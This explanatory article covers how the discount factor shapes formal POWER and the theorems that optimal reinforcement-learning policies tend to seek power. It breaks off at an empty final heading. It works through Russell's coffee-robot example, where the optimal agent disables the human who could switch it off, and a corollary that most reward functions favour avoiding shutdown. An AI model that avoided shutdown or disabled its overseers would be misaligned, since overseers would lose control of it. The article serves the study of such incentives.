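# How the discount factor changes formal power and goal-reaching values

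## What are the discount factor, optimal value and formal power?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, at each step. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most versions of the task count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward by the discount factor, γ (gamma), for each step of delay. If γ is near 0, rewards more than a step or two away count for almost nothing, but if γ is near 1, a reward a thousand steps away can still determine what the agent should do now.

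The discount factor γ, which engineers mostly treat as a setting to tune, also matters to an argument in AI safety. Some researchers expect that a capable agent would benefit from gaining control over its surroundings whatever its objective, and the case looks stronger the more weight the agent gives to the distant future. Alex Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Their definition of power includes γ, and several of their theorems hold only when γ is at or close enough to 1.

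### The decision process and the discount

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Turner's LessWrong post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the theory to a general audience using Pac-Man, where the state is the game screen. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

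Turner and colleagues attach reward to states, so an agent collects R(s) for every step it spends in state s. If it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted return is

$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even when the task never ends. The standard method for computing values, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of the states that follow it, then converges reliably.

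But γ also changes which behaviour is best. If the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, the later reward is worth 2γ, so waiting is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.5. Raising γ can also change the best choice and then change it back, so "a higher γ favours the patient option" is only a decent first guess. For example, if the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 2 at once and 9 two steps later, and the right branch gives a single reward of 9 after one step, then left is worth 2 + 9γ² and right is worth 9γ. Left is better when γ is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and right is better in between. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains small fork worlds of both kinds, one where the best branch switches once, at 0.5, and one where it switches and then switches back.

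The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so a small change in γ can change the horizon greatly. The effective horizon is only a rough guide to how far ahead reward still counts, since a bit over a third of the total weight lies beyond it at all three settings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. For a constant γ, that is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Covering 99% of the weight takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

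### Three meanings of "horizon"

People also use "horizon" for the length of an episode, which is one complete run of a task, such as a single game. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes finite-horizon tasks, where every run lasts the same number of steps, from episodic tasks, where a run stops on reaching an end state and its length can vary. Episode length is a feature of the task, while γ is part of how the task is scored. In a game that never lasts more than 20 moves, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes almost no difference.

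*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) uses the fact that a discount can stand in for a probability distribution over episode lengths. If the chance that an episode lasts long enough to include each step equals the discount weight on that step, the expected undiscounted reward equals the discounted return. With a constant γ, the episode has a 1−γ chance of ending after every step and lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore ranks policies just as an undiscounted agent would if the episode had a 1% chance of ending after each step.

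Planning depth, which is separate from the discount factor, is the number of steps ahead for which an agent can work out the consequences of its actions. For example, a program that searches five moves ahead with γ = 0.999 puts heavy weight on rewards beyond the reach of its search. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a version of planning depth called the effective planning window, which is the smallest number of steps W such that a planner can ignore every reward after W steps and still choose optimally. (The "effective horizon" in the title is a separate quantity, and is not 1/(1−γ).) The theory of formal power leaves out planning depth and assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function and γ, however much computation that would take.

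### The dispute behind the definition

On 26 September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans that drive, and there is no reason to expect it in AI systems, which never went through evolution.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the online argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied with a toy MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. Russell pointed out that the optimal policy presses the button, even though nobody built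 in a survival instinct. LeCun answered that the incentive vanishes once the coffee arrives, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador granted that such solutions exist but thought them neither natural nor likely, and he said the set of scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal was close to "measure 0".

The best action in Russell's example depends on γ if we add that pressing the button takes a step. Suppose the coffee takes 10 steps, the human switches the agent off with probability 1% at each step, and pressing the button removes that risk from the next step on. Pressing delays the coffee by one step, which multiplies its expected value by γ, and removes nine of the ten risky steps, which multiplies it by 1/0.99⁹. Pressing is therefore optimal only when γ exceeds 0.99⁹, about 0.914. An agent with γ = 0.99 presses the button, while one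 with γ = 0.9 goes straight for the coffee.

Neither side had a way to settle Zador's point about how common such cases are. Turner later wrote on his website, turntrout, that the debaters should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, or, depending on which danger one has in mind, how likely an agent is to learn to seek power. The 2021 paper addresses the first question. Turner has since become much more doubtful of its practical value. In a note added to the LessWrong post in May 2023, he stands by the narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

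### From optimal value to POWER

The definition rests on a way of separating what the world allows from what the reward function favours. Fix a starting state s and a policy π. The visit distribution lists, for each state, how often the policy visits it, with a visit t steps from now counting γᵗ:

$$f^{\pi,s}(s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s')$$

Suppose an agent starts in state A and alternates forever between A and B. Its discounted visits total 1/(1−γ²) for A and γ/(1−γ²) for B, or about 5.26 and 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The entries of any visit distribution sum to the effective horizon, which is 10 here.

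A policy's value is its visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, state by state, and added up. The optimal value is the best that any policy can do:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{s'} f^{\pi,s}(s')\,R(s')$$

Changing the reward function doesn't affect which visit distributions are available, only which of them is optimal. We can measure how good a state s is for reward functions in general by averaging its optimal value over a probability distribution 𝒟 of reward functions. This mean is the average optimal value, E[V*(s,γ)].

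The agent knows its reward function and optimises for it before the average is taken, and this order matters a lot. Suppose the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, and that their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The better of the two has an expected reward of 2/3 (n/(n+1) for n such states). If the agent had to choose before learning the rewards, it could expect only 1/2, however many options it had. The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 is the value of having a choice, and average optimal value includes it.

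Turner and colleagues then make two corrections. Their measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Multiplying by 1−γ removes the growth of optimal value with the effective horizon. A terminal state is one that no action can leave, and in this theory the agent stays there and collects its reward at every step forever. If the expected reward is 1/2, the state's average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999, and it diverges as γ approaches 1, even though the agent has no more control at 500 than at 5.

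Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent receives no matter what it does next. Leaving that reward in would hide the effect of choice, especially at low γ. For the agent with two places to stay, the average optimal value times 1−γ is (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3. At γ = 0.1 that is 0.517, close to the 0.5 it would be with no choice. Once R(s) is subtracted, every remaining reward is at least one step in the future and carries at least one factor of γ. Dividing by γ cancels one such factor, and the same agent then has a POWER of 2/3.

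The formula gives a weighted average of future reward, starting from the next step, with weights that sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, so Turner and colleagues use its limits there.

### Three states compared

A small example from their paper shows the definition at work, again with independent uniform rewards on every state.

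The simplest state is a terminal one. There is a single possible future, so POWER is the mean reward, 1/2, at every γ.

Next, take a loop of two states, A and B, with one resting place. In A the agent can stay put or move to B. From B it can only go back to A. Write a and b for the two rewards and start in A. If a is at least b, the best policy stays in A and averages a. If b is larger, the best policy goes back and forth, collecting b, a, b, a and so on, and the discounting gives b a share of 1/(1+γ) and a the remaining γ/(1+γ). Both cases fit one expression, (max(a,b) + γa)/(1+γ). Since the larger of two uniform rewards averages 2/3 and a alone averages 1/2,

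$$\mathrm{POWER}(A,\gamma) = \frac{2/3 + \gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$$

From the last state, the agent can reach either of two resting places in one step and stay there. It gets the larger of their two rewards from that step onwards, so POWER is 2/3 for every γ.

| State | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two-state loop, one resting place | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
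| Two resting places | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The middle row falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises. When only the next step counts, the agent in A can choose between two states, which is as good as anything in the example. When later steps count too, A's POWER is lower because the agent can never stay in B for more than one step. A longer effective horizon can therefore lower a state's POWER as well as raise it, depending on whether the agent can keep its nearby options.

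### Values for a single goal

POWER averages over a distribution of reward functions. Much practical work instead uses the goal-conditioned value, which is the value of a state when the reward is for reaching one specified goal state. A closely related quantity is temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which means the fewest possible steps unless another policy is named. The goal-conditioned value includes γ because the reward for arriving is discounted for every step taken, while temporal distance only counts the steps.

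## What does formal power measure when the discount factor is near zero, and when it is one?

As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches the reward the agent can expect from the best next state. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the reward per step the agent can expect from the best pattern of states it can settle into. These two limits can depend on almost entirely different parts of the world.

Both limits are easier to see in an equivalent form of the definition. Everything the agent collects after the current state starts from whichever state comes next, so Turner and colleagues also write

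$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}\,V^*_R(s',\gamma)\Big]$$

For each reward function R, the agent picks the action a whose next state s′ has the highest optimal value on average.

### γ = 0: the best next state

When γ is 0, the optimal value of the next state is just that state's own reward, which leaves

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,0) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}\,R(s')\Big]$$

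As the discount factor approaches zero, formal power approaches the expected highest reward among the states the agent can reach in one step. If the agent can choose any of n next states, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this is n/(n+1). States further away make no difference, so a next state that traps the agent forever counts as much as one from which it can reach every other state.

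At γ = 0, POWER depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, and an action with a random result is worth only the average reward of its possible results. Suppose one action leads to state U for certain, and another tosses a fair coin between two other states. The agent could end up in any of three states, but its POWER is 31/48, about 0.646. That is less than the 2/3 it would have if it could choose between just two states, because the average of two rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward is.

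### γ = 1: the best pattern that lasts

In the other limit we need to know where a policy spends its time in the long run. The entries of a visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying by 1−γ turns them into shares that add up to one. The recurrent state distribution (RSD) of a policy π from state s is the limit of those shares:

$$d^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma\to 1}(1-\gamma)\,f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

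For an agent that alternates between A and B, the shares are 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ), and both tend to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small graph, relabeled here. From the start, the agent can step into a left hall, a right hall or a dead end, where it stays forever. The left hall leads to A or B, which form the two-state loop from the previous section. The agent can stay in A but not in B. The right hall leads to C or D, and the agent can stay in either or switch between them. The agent cannot return from a hall to the start.

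Take the policy that goes through the right hall to C and rests there.

| State | Discounted visits | Share of the total | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1−γ | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Right hall | γ | γ(1−γ) | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| C | γ²/(1−γ) | γ² | 0.810 | 0.980 | 1 |

The agent still passes through the start and the hall, but a single visit to each is a negligible share of an endless run. Six RSDs are available from the start: resting in the dead end, A, C or D, alternating between A and B, and alternating between C and D. The last is dominated, meaning no reward function makes it the only best choice. It earns the average of C's and D's rewards, and the agent could do at least as well by resting in the better one. Alternating between A and B isn't dominated, because the agent can't rest in B and has no other way to keep collecting B's reward.

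POWER at γ = 1 is the expected best average reward over the RSDs that the agent can reach:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,1) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{d\,\in\,\mathrm{RSD}(s)} \sum_{s'} d(s')\,R(s')\Big]$$

With uniform rewards, the states of this graph compare as follows.

| State | States one step away | POWER at γ = 0 | Non-dominated RSDs | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | both halls, dead end | 0.750 | 5 | 0.808 |
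| Right hall, C or D | C, D | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Left hall or A | A, B | 0.667 | 2 | 0.583 |
| B | A | 0.500 | 2 | 0.583 |
| Dead end | itself | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |

The start's POWER is 0.750 when the discount factor is near zero and 0.808 when it is one. The first value depends on the rewards of the two halls and the dead end, and the second on those of the dead end, A, B, C and D, so only the dead end's reward affects both. The number of RSDs isn't enough to determine POWER. The left and right halls have two each, but the left hall's two are less varied because alternating between A and B shares half its reward with resting in A.

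Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the expected maximum reward over all states. When rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, a state's POWER equals this bound at γ = 0 only if the agent can move from that state to any state in one step. At γ = 1, it equals the bound only if the agent can eventually reach any state with certainty and stay there.

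### Why temporary reward drops out

A classical result about discounted values explains the limit. Take a policy π and write its value from state s as

$$V^{\pi}(s,\gamma) = \frac{g^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^{\pi}(s) + e^{\pi}(s,\gamma)$$

The gain, g, is the policy's long-run average reward per step. The bias, h, is how much more or less reward the policy collects in total than it would if it earned g at every step from the first. The error e shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces this form to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. The form is the start of an infinite series, which *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits to Miller and Veinott.

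For example, suppose the start and the right hall each give a reward of 1 and C gives 0.2. The policy that goes to C and stays there has a gain of 0.2. Its bias is 1.6, because it receives 0.8 more than the gain in each of the first two states. At γ = 0.99 the gain term is 20, the bias is 1.6 and the third term is −0.008, so the value is 21.592. At γ = 0.999 the gain term grows tenfold to 200, the bias stays at 1.6 and the third term shrinks to −0.0008.

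Multiplying by 1−γ, as POWER does, leaves the gain unchanged and shrinks the bias term to zero as γ approaches 1. The bias can still decide what the agent does at any particular γ below 1. Suppose the dead end gives a reward of 0.205, slightly more than C. Going straight there has a gain of 0.205 and a bias of 0.795. At γ = 0.99, the dead end's higher gain gives it an advantage of 0.5, but C's higher bias gives C an advantage of about 0.8, so the agent prefers C. The preference flips at γ = 0.99375, and the dead end is best above that. A Blackwell-optimal policy is one that is optimal at every γ above some threshold, as going to the dead end is here. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates the theorem that such a policy also has the highest possible gain.

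To get from single policies to POWER, we have to take the limit inside both the maximum over policies and the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that we can do this when the world has finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded. They consider policies that fix one action for each state, and such a world has only finitely many of these.

The argument can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent climbs an endless ladder whose rungs give no reward. From rung n it can step off to a state where it stays forever and receives a reward of 1−1/n per step. For each γ below 1 there is a best rung to leave from, about the 10th at γ = 0.99 and about the 32nd at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the best rung rises without bound, so the limit of these optimal policies is to climb forever and receive no reward.

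Economists have looked for conditions that rule out such cases. Nishimura and Stachurski (2006), in *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes*, build on Dutta's result that, for a standard class of problems, the limit of discounted-optimal policies maximises average reward if the gap in optimal value between each state and a fixed reference state stays within bounds that don't depend on γ. They verify this condition for a model of economic growth with bounded utility and output, and note that it always fails if utility has no upper limit.

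### Between the endpoints, step by step

For γ strictly between 0 and 1, we can split POWER into contributions from each future step. Let m_t(γ) be the reward that the agent receives t steps from now, averaged over reward functions, when it follows the optimal policy for each reward function at that γ. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,m_t(\gamma)$$

The first ten steps carry 65% of the weight at γ = 0.9 and just under 10% at γ = 0.99.

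The discount factor sets the weight on each step in this formula, and it can also change m_t by changing which policy is optimal.

Sometimes the second effect is absent. Suppose the agent chooses between two states that both lead to the same three states, which all lead to a single dead end. Its first choice doesn't change its later options, so at any γ it takes the best state available at each step. With uniform rewards, m₁ is 2/3, m₂ is 3/4 and every later m_t is 1/2. POWER is then (1−γ)(2/3 + 3γ/4) + γ²/2, which is 0.667 at γ = 0, 0.539 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 1.

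In other worlds the agent has to trade one step off against another. Let one branch of a fork pass through P and come to rest in Q, while the other leads straight to U and stays there. When γ is close to 0, the agent compares P with U, so m₁ is 2/3 and every later m_t is 7/12. When γ is close to 1 the agent compares Q with U, and the numbers swap: m₁ is 7/12 and every later m_t is 2/3. POWER works out as

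$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{12}$$

Power is 2/3 at both ends of γ's range and lowest, at 31/48, when γ is 0.5. The coin toss above also gives 31/48, for the same reason. At γ = 0.5 the first branch is worth the plain average of P and Q, which is less likely than a single reward to be very high.

### Forced delay

Suppose the agent is in a corridor, where it has no choice for ℓ steps until it arrives at a state z. If every reward has mean μ, the formula by time step reduces to

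$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\mu + \gamma^{\ell}\,\mathrm{POWER}(z,\gamma)$$

POWER at the entrance to a corridor leading to z is a weighted average of the mean reward, which the agent gets before it reaches z, and the POWER of z, which it gets afterwards. For a corridor of ℓ steps, the weights are 1 − γ^ℓ and γ^ℓ, the shares of the discounted future before and after arrival. If z is one step from two states where the agent can stay, its POWER is 2/3 at every γ. With a ten-step corridor and γ = 0.9, γ^ℓ is 0.349, so POWER at the entrance is 0.651 × 1/2 + 0.349 × 2/3, or 0.558.

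| Length of corridor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.558 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| 100 steps | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.667 |

A corridor as long as the effective horizon removes a little under two-thirds of the advantage of having the choice at its end. At γ = 1, a corridor of any length leaves that advantage unchanged.

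### What continuity guarantees

POWER has no jumps as γ changes, including at the two ends. Turner and colleagues prove something slightly stronger, called Lipschitz continuity: for a given world and range of rewards there is a constant L such that

$$|\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma_1) - \mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma_2)| \le L\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|$$

Each policy's share of time in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. After multiplication by 1−γ, this ratio stays finite for γ between 0 and 1, so its slope is bounded. There are finitely many states and policies, so one bound covers them all, and it still holds after taking the best policy and averaging over reward functions.

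Continuity in γ connects the theorems at γ = 1 to agents that discount. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at every γ close enough to 1. If the gap at γ = 1 is δ, the order can't reverse while 1−γ is below δ/(2L).

But L depends on the world. At the entrance to the corridor, the slope of POWER at γ = 1 is ℓ/6, which is 1.7 for ten steps and 167 for a thousand. No single γ is close enough to 1 for every world, so a designer who knows only that γ = 0.999 can't tell from this theorem whether the limit describes the agent. Continuity also doesn't imply that POWER, or the gap between two states, always rises or always falls as γ increases. In the P, Q and U example, POWER falls and then recovers.

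### When a move lowers POWER at γ = 1

At γ = 1, s′ has no more POWER than s if the agent can reach s′ from s with certainty. The agent could travel from s to s′ and continue from there, and the journey would not affect its average reward.

In a deterministic world where rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, POWER falls if and only if the move cuts the agent off from at least one non-dominated RSD. If the agent loses such an RSD, it loses the uniquely best outcome for some share of reward functions, which lowers the average over all reward functions. If it loses none, the best average reward it can get stays the same for every reward function.

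In the small graph, stepping from the start into the right hall lowers POWER from 0.808 to 0.667, because the agent can no longer reach A, the loop between A and B, or the dead end. Moving from the hall to C does not change POWER, since the agent can still rest in C or D.

POWER at γ = 1 is therefore the same everywhere in a world where every state can reach every other, because each state has at least as much POWER as every other. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a world by its standard name, a communicating MDP. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a communicating MDP because the optimal average reward then doesn't depend on where the agent starts. POWER at γ = 1 is that optimal average reward, averaged over reward functions.

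For instance, a robot that can roam freely around a building has the same POWER at γ = 1 in a cupboard as in the central hall. Locking it in a room that it could escape after a year's work doesn't change its POWER. POWER falls if the robot does something irreversible that also removes some of its long-run options, such as falling down a shaft with no way out. This is a narrow notion of control, since much of what we ordinarily call losing power is something we could reverse with enough time.

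Differences return when γ falls below 1, but between neighbouring states they stay small while γ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. The gap between A and B in the small graph is well inside that bound, at 0.167 for γ = 0, 0.009 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.99. Summing the bound along a path shows that two states 20 reversible steps apart can differ by at most 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999.

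### Where chance changes the picture

The result about communicating worlds also holds when transitions are random. In a finite world, if the agent always has some chance of getting from any state to any other, it can keep trying until it succeeds.

The rule about moves that lower POWER needs more care, because some states can be reached only by luck. Suppose the first step is a coin toss between a dead end and a state H. From H, the agent can either stay or move to the dead end. With uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 7/12 before the toss, 2/3 in H and 1/2 in the dead end. An agent that lands in H has therefore gained POWER by moving to a state it could already reach. In H it can choose to stay forever, but before the toss no policy gives it more than an even chance of doing so.

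When transitions are random, some RSDs available from s′ may not be available from the state the agent starts in, even if the agent can reach s′ with certainty. The agent may need to take one action in some state on the way to s′ and a different action there afterwards, and a policy that fixes one action per state can't do both. Moving to s′ still doesn't increase POWER at γ = 1, because in a finite world these fixed policies achieve the same optimal value as policies that remember the past.

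Random transitions can also create options that matter at every γ below 1 but not at γ = 1. Suppose an agent can go directly to either of two resting places, or to a third state that leads to each of them with probability 1/2. Going through the third state is worthwhile when its reward is high and the two resting places have nearly equal rewards. With uniformly distributed rewards, that route is optimal for a fraction 2(1−γ)/(3(2−γ)) of reward functions, which is 6.1% at γ = 0.9 and 0.66% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, the third state's reward no longer counts, so the route is worth the average of the two resting places, which is never more than the better one.

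## What do the theorems prove about power-seeking when the discount factor is one?

At γ = 1, a state's POWER depends only on the lasting patterns of states that the agent can still reach from it. This is a fact about the environment and doesn't determine what an agent will do there. Almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 in its shutdown state and 0 everywhere else will shut itself down as soon as it can. Turner and colleagues therefore prove claims about "most" reward functions, and what those claims mean depends heavily on how they define "most".

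### Counting permutations

There are infinitely many reward functions, so we need to define "most" before we can say that most of them favour something. We could choose a probability distribution over them, as the earlier examples did with independent uniform rewards, but we would then have to justify that choice. The published paper avoids this by grouping each reward function R with every function obtained by reassigning R's rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues call this set the orbit of R.

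Let f and g be two numbers that depend on the reward function, such as the values of two actions. Then f is at least g "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, f is greater than g at least as often as it is smaller:

$$\#\{R' \in \mathrm{orbit}(R) : f(R') > g(R')\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \mathrm{orbit}(R) : f(R') < g(R')\} \quad\text{for every } R$$

Here is how the count works in a world with six states. From the start state, the agent can move to a hall or to a terminal state called Off. The hall leads to X, Y and Z, and the agent stays in whichever it enters. Suppose the reward is 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere. The orbit of this reward function has six members, one for each state that could have the 1. For each member, we can compare the best long-run average reward the agent can get after each of its two possible first moves.

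| State with the reward of 1 | Best average through Off | Best average through the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 |
| X, Y or Z | 0 | 1 |
| Start or hall | 0 | 0 |

The hall is better under three members of the orbit, Off is better under one, and they tie under the other two. If all six rewards are different, the orbit has 720 members. Off has the highest reward of the four resting places in 180 of them, and X, Y or Z has it in the other 540.

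Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the rule, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. The rule also covers uncertainty about the reward function, where we start from a probability distribution over reward functions and permute the states in it. If the distribution gives every state an independent reward from the same source, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the comparison has to hold for that distribution.

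### The swap argument

In the six-state world, the hall is better at least as often as Off in every orbit, whatever the rewards are. The proof pairs up reward functions:

1. Take any member of the orbit under which Off is better. Off's reward must be higher than the rewards of X, Y and Z.
2. Swap the rewards of Off and X and leave the others alone. The result belongs to the same orbit, and X now has the highest reward of the four, so the hall is better.
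3. Swap the same two rewards again and the original reward function returns. Two different members that favour Off therefore can't turn into the same member that favours the hall.
4. Every member that favours Off thus has its own partner that favours the hall, so there are at least as many partners as originals.

Swapping Off with Y or with Z works just as well. The three swaps give different reward assignments, since the highest reward ends up in X, in Y or in Z, so the hall is better at least three times as often as Off. The pairing doesn't work in the other direction, because if Y has the highest reward, swapping Off with X doesn't make Off the best place.

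Turner and colleagues use the same pairing for whole sets of outcomes. The pairing relies on the names of states not mattering. If we swap the rewards of Off and X, then X is worth what Off was worth before. Extra options on the hall's side can raise the best reward available there but can't lower it.

The swap must also leave the value of every other outcome unchanged. In the earlier example, the left hall leads to a loop of two states, A and B, where the agent can stay in A but not in B. Suppose the only alternative to that hall is a dead end. The dead end and A are both single resting places, but they are not best equally often. With uniformly distributed rewards, the dead end is best for 5/12 of reward functions, resting in A for 1/3, and alternating between A and B for 1/4. This is because moving a high reward into A also raises the value of the loop, which is better than resting in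 A whenever B's reward is higher than A's. We can therefore compare the dead end with everything beyond the left hall (5/12 against 7/12), but not with A alone.

### What holds at every discount factor

With γ below 1, the swap can fail even in the six-state world. Suppose Off gives 0.75, X gives 0.8 and the other states give 0. An agent on its way to X collects nothing in the hall, so at γ = 0.9 its discounted average from the next step on is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and Off is better. After the swap, Off gives 0.8 and the route to X gives 0.675, so Off is still better. Both reward functions favor Off, so the swap doesn't pair either of them with one that favors the hall. At γ = 0.99 the pairing works, because the route to X gives 0.792 before the swap, which is more than Off's 0.75.

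Proposition 6.9 in the published paper gets around this by requiring a more exact symmetry. It compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state. If some permutation of the states turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a, then for most reward functions and at every γ from 0 to 1, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ and is at least as likely to be optimal. The POWER result requires that the agent can't return to the original state after a′. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at the original state. If a also offers an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

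The symmetry has to be exact because a visit distribution depends on when the agent visits each state as well as how often. In the six-state world, the agent can reach Off in one step and stay there. Nothing beyond the hall matches that, since X, Y and Z are all two steps away. If we let the agent stay in the hall itself, swapping Off with the hall gives an exact match, and the proposition applies at every γ. The proposition is hard to apply outside simple examples because a single step of delay can decide whether it holds, and routes to different outcomes rarely have matching lengths.

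### What holds at γ = 1

At γ = 1, delays no longer matter, so the theorems require a weaker symmetry. It only has to match recurrent state distributions (RSDs), the long-run shares of time that policies spend in each state.

By Proposition 6.12, if the RSDs available from state s include a copy of every non-dominated RSD available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most reward functions. For example, from the right hall of the earlier graph, the agent can reach C and D, then stay in either or switch between them. Relabeling A as C and B as D turns the left hall's options, resting in A and the A–B loop, into resting in C and the C–D loop. The right hall therefore has a copy of everything available from the left hall, plus the option of resting in D.

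At γ = 1, POWER for a single reward function is the best average reward the agent can get, and the right hall's advantage can be slight. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the right hall is better when the 1 is in C or D and the left hall is better when it is in A or B, so that orbit splits evenly. If one state has 0 and the rest have 1, the right hall is better when the 0 is in A, and the left hall is never better.

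Theorem 6.13 is about behaviour. It concerns average-optimal policies, which are those with the highest long-run average reward from every state. Take two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that the agent can reach from its current state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no other non-dominated RSD shares a state with either set. Then, for most reward functions,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{an average-optimal policy ends up in } D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(\text{an average-optimal policy ends up in } D')$$

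For a single reward function, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The condition about shared states rules out comparisons such as the one between the dead end and A.

### Why this implies avoiding shutdown

A terminal state's RSD has the agent spend all of its time in that state. Corollary 6.14 compares one such RSD with every other RSD available to the agent. If the agent can reach at least one other state where it can stay forever, then for most reward functions avoiding the terminal state is average-optimal at least as often as ending up there. If it can reach at least two other such states, the reverse claim is false. The condition about shared states is met because the two sides of the comparison include every available RSD, so the swap has no others to change.

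To apply the corollary to shutdown, we treat shutdown as a terminal state that the agent can avoid. How hard it is to avoid shutdown makes no difference, because even a thousand unrewarded steps spent disabling the off switch would not change the long-run average reward.

The conclusion depends on this model of shutdown. If the designers repair the agent and restart it, shutdown is a temporary state and the corollary doesn't apply. The corollary also doesn't apply if every policy carries some small risk of destruction at every step, because the agent will then certainly be destroyed eventually. That leaves only one RSD, and every policy has the same average reward. In an earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't suit environments with a single RSD. A physical machine with any unavoidable chance of permanent failure also has only one RSD if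 we take "forever" literally.

### How large the majority is

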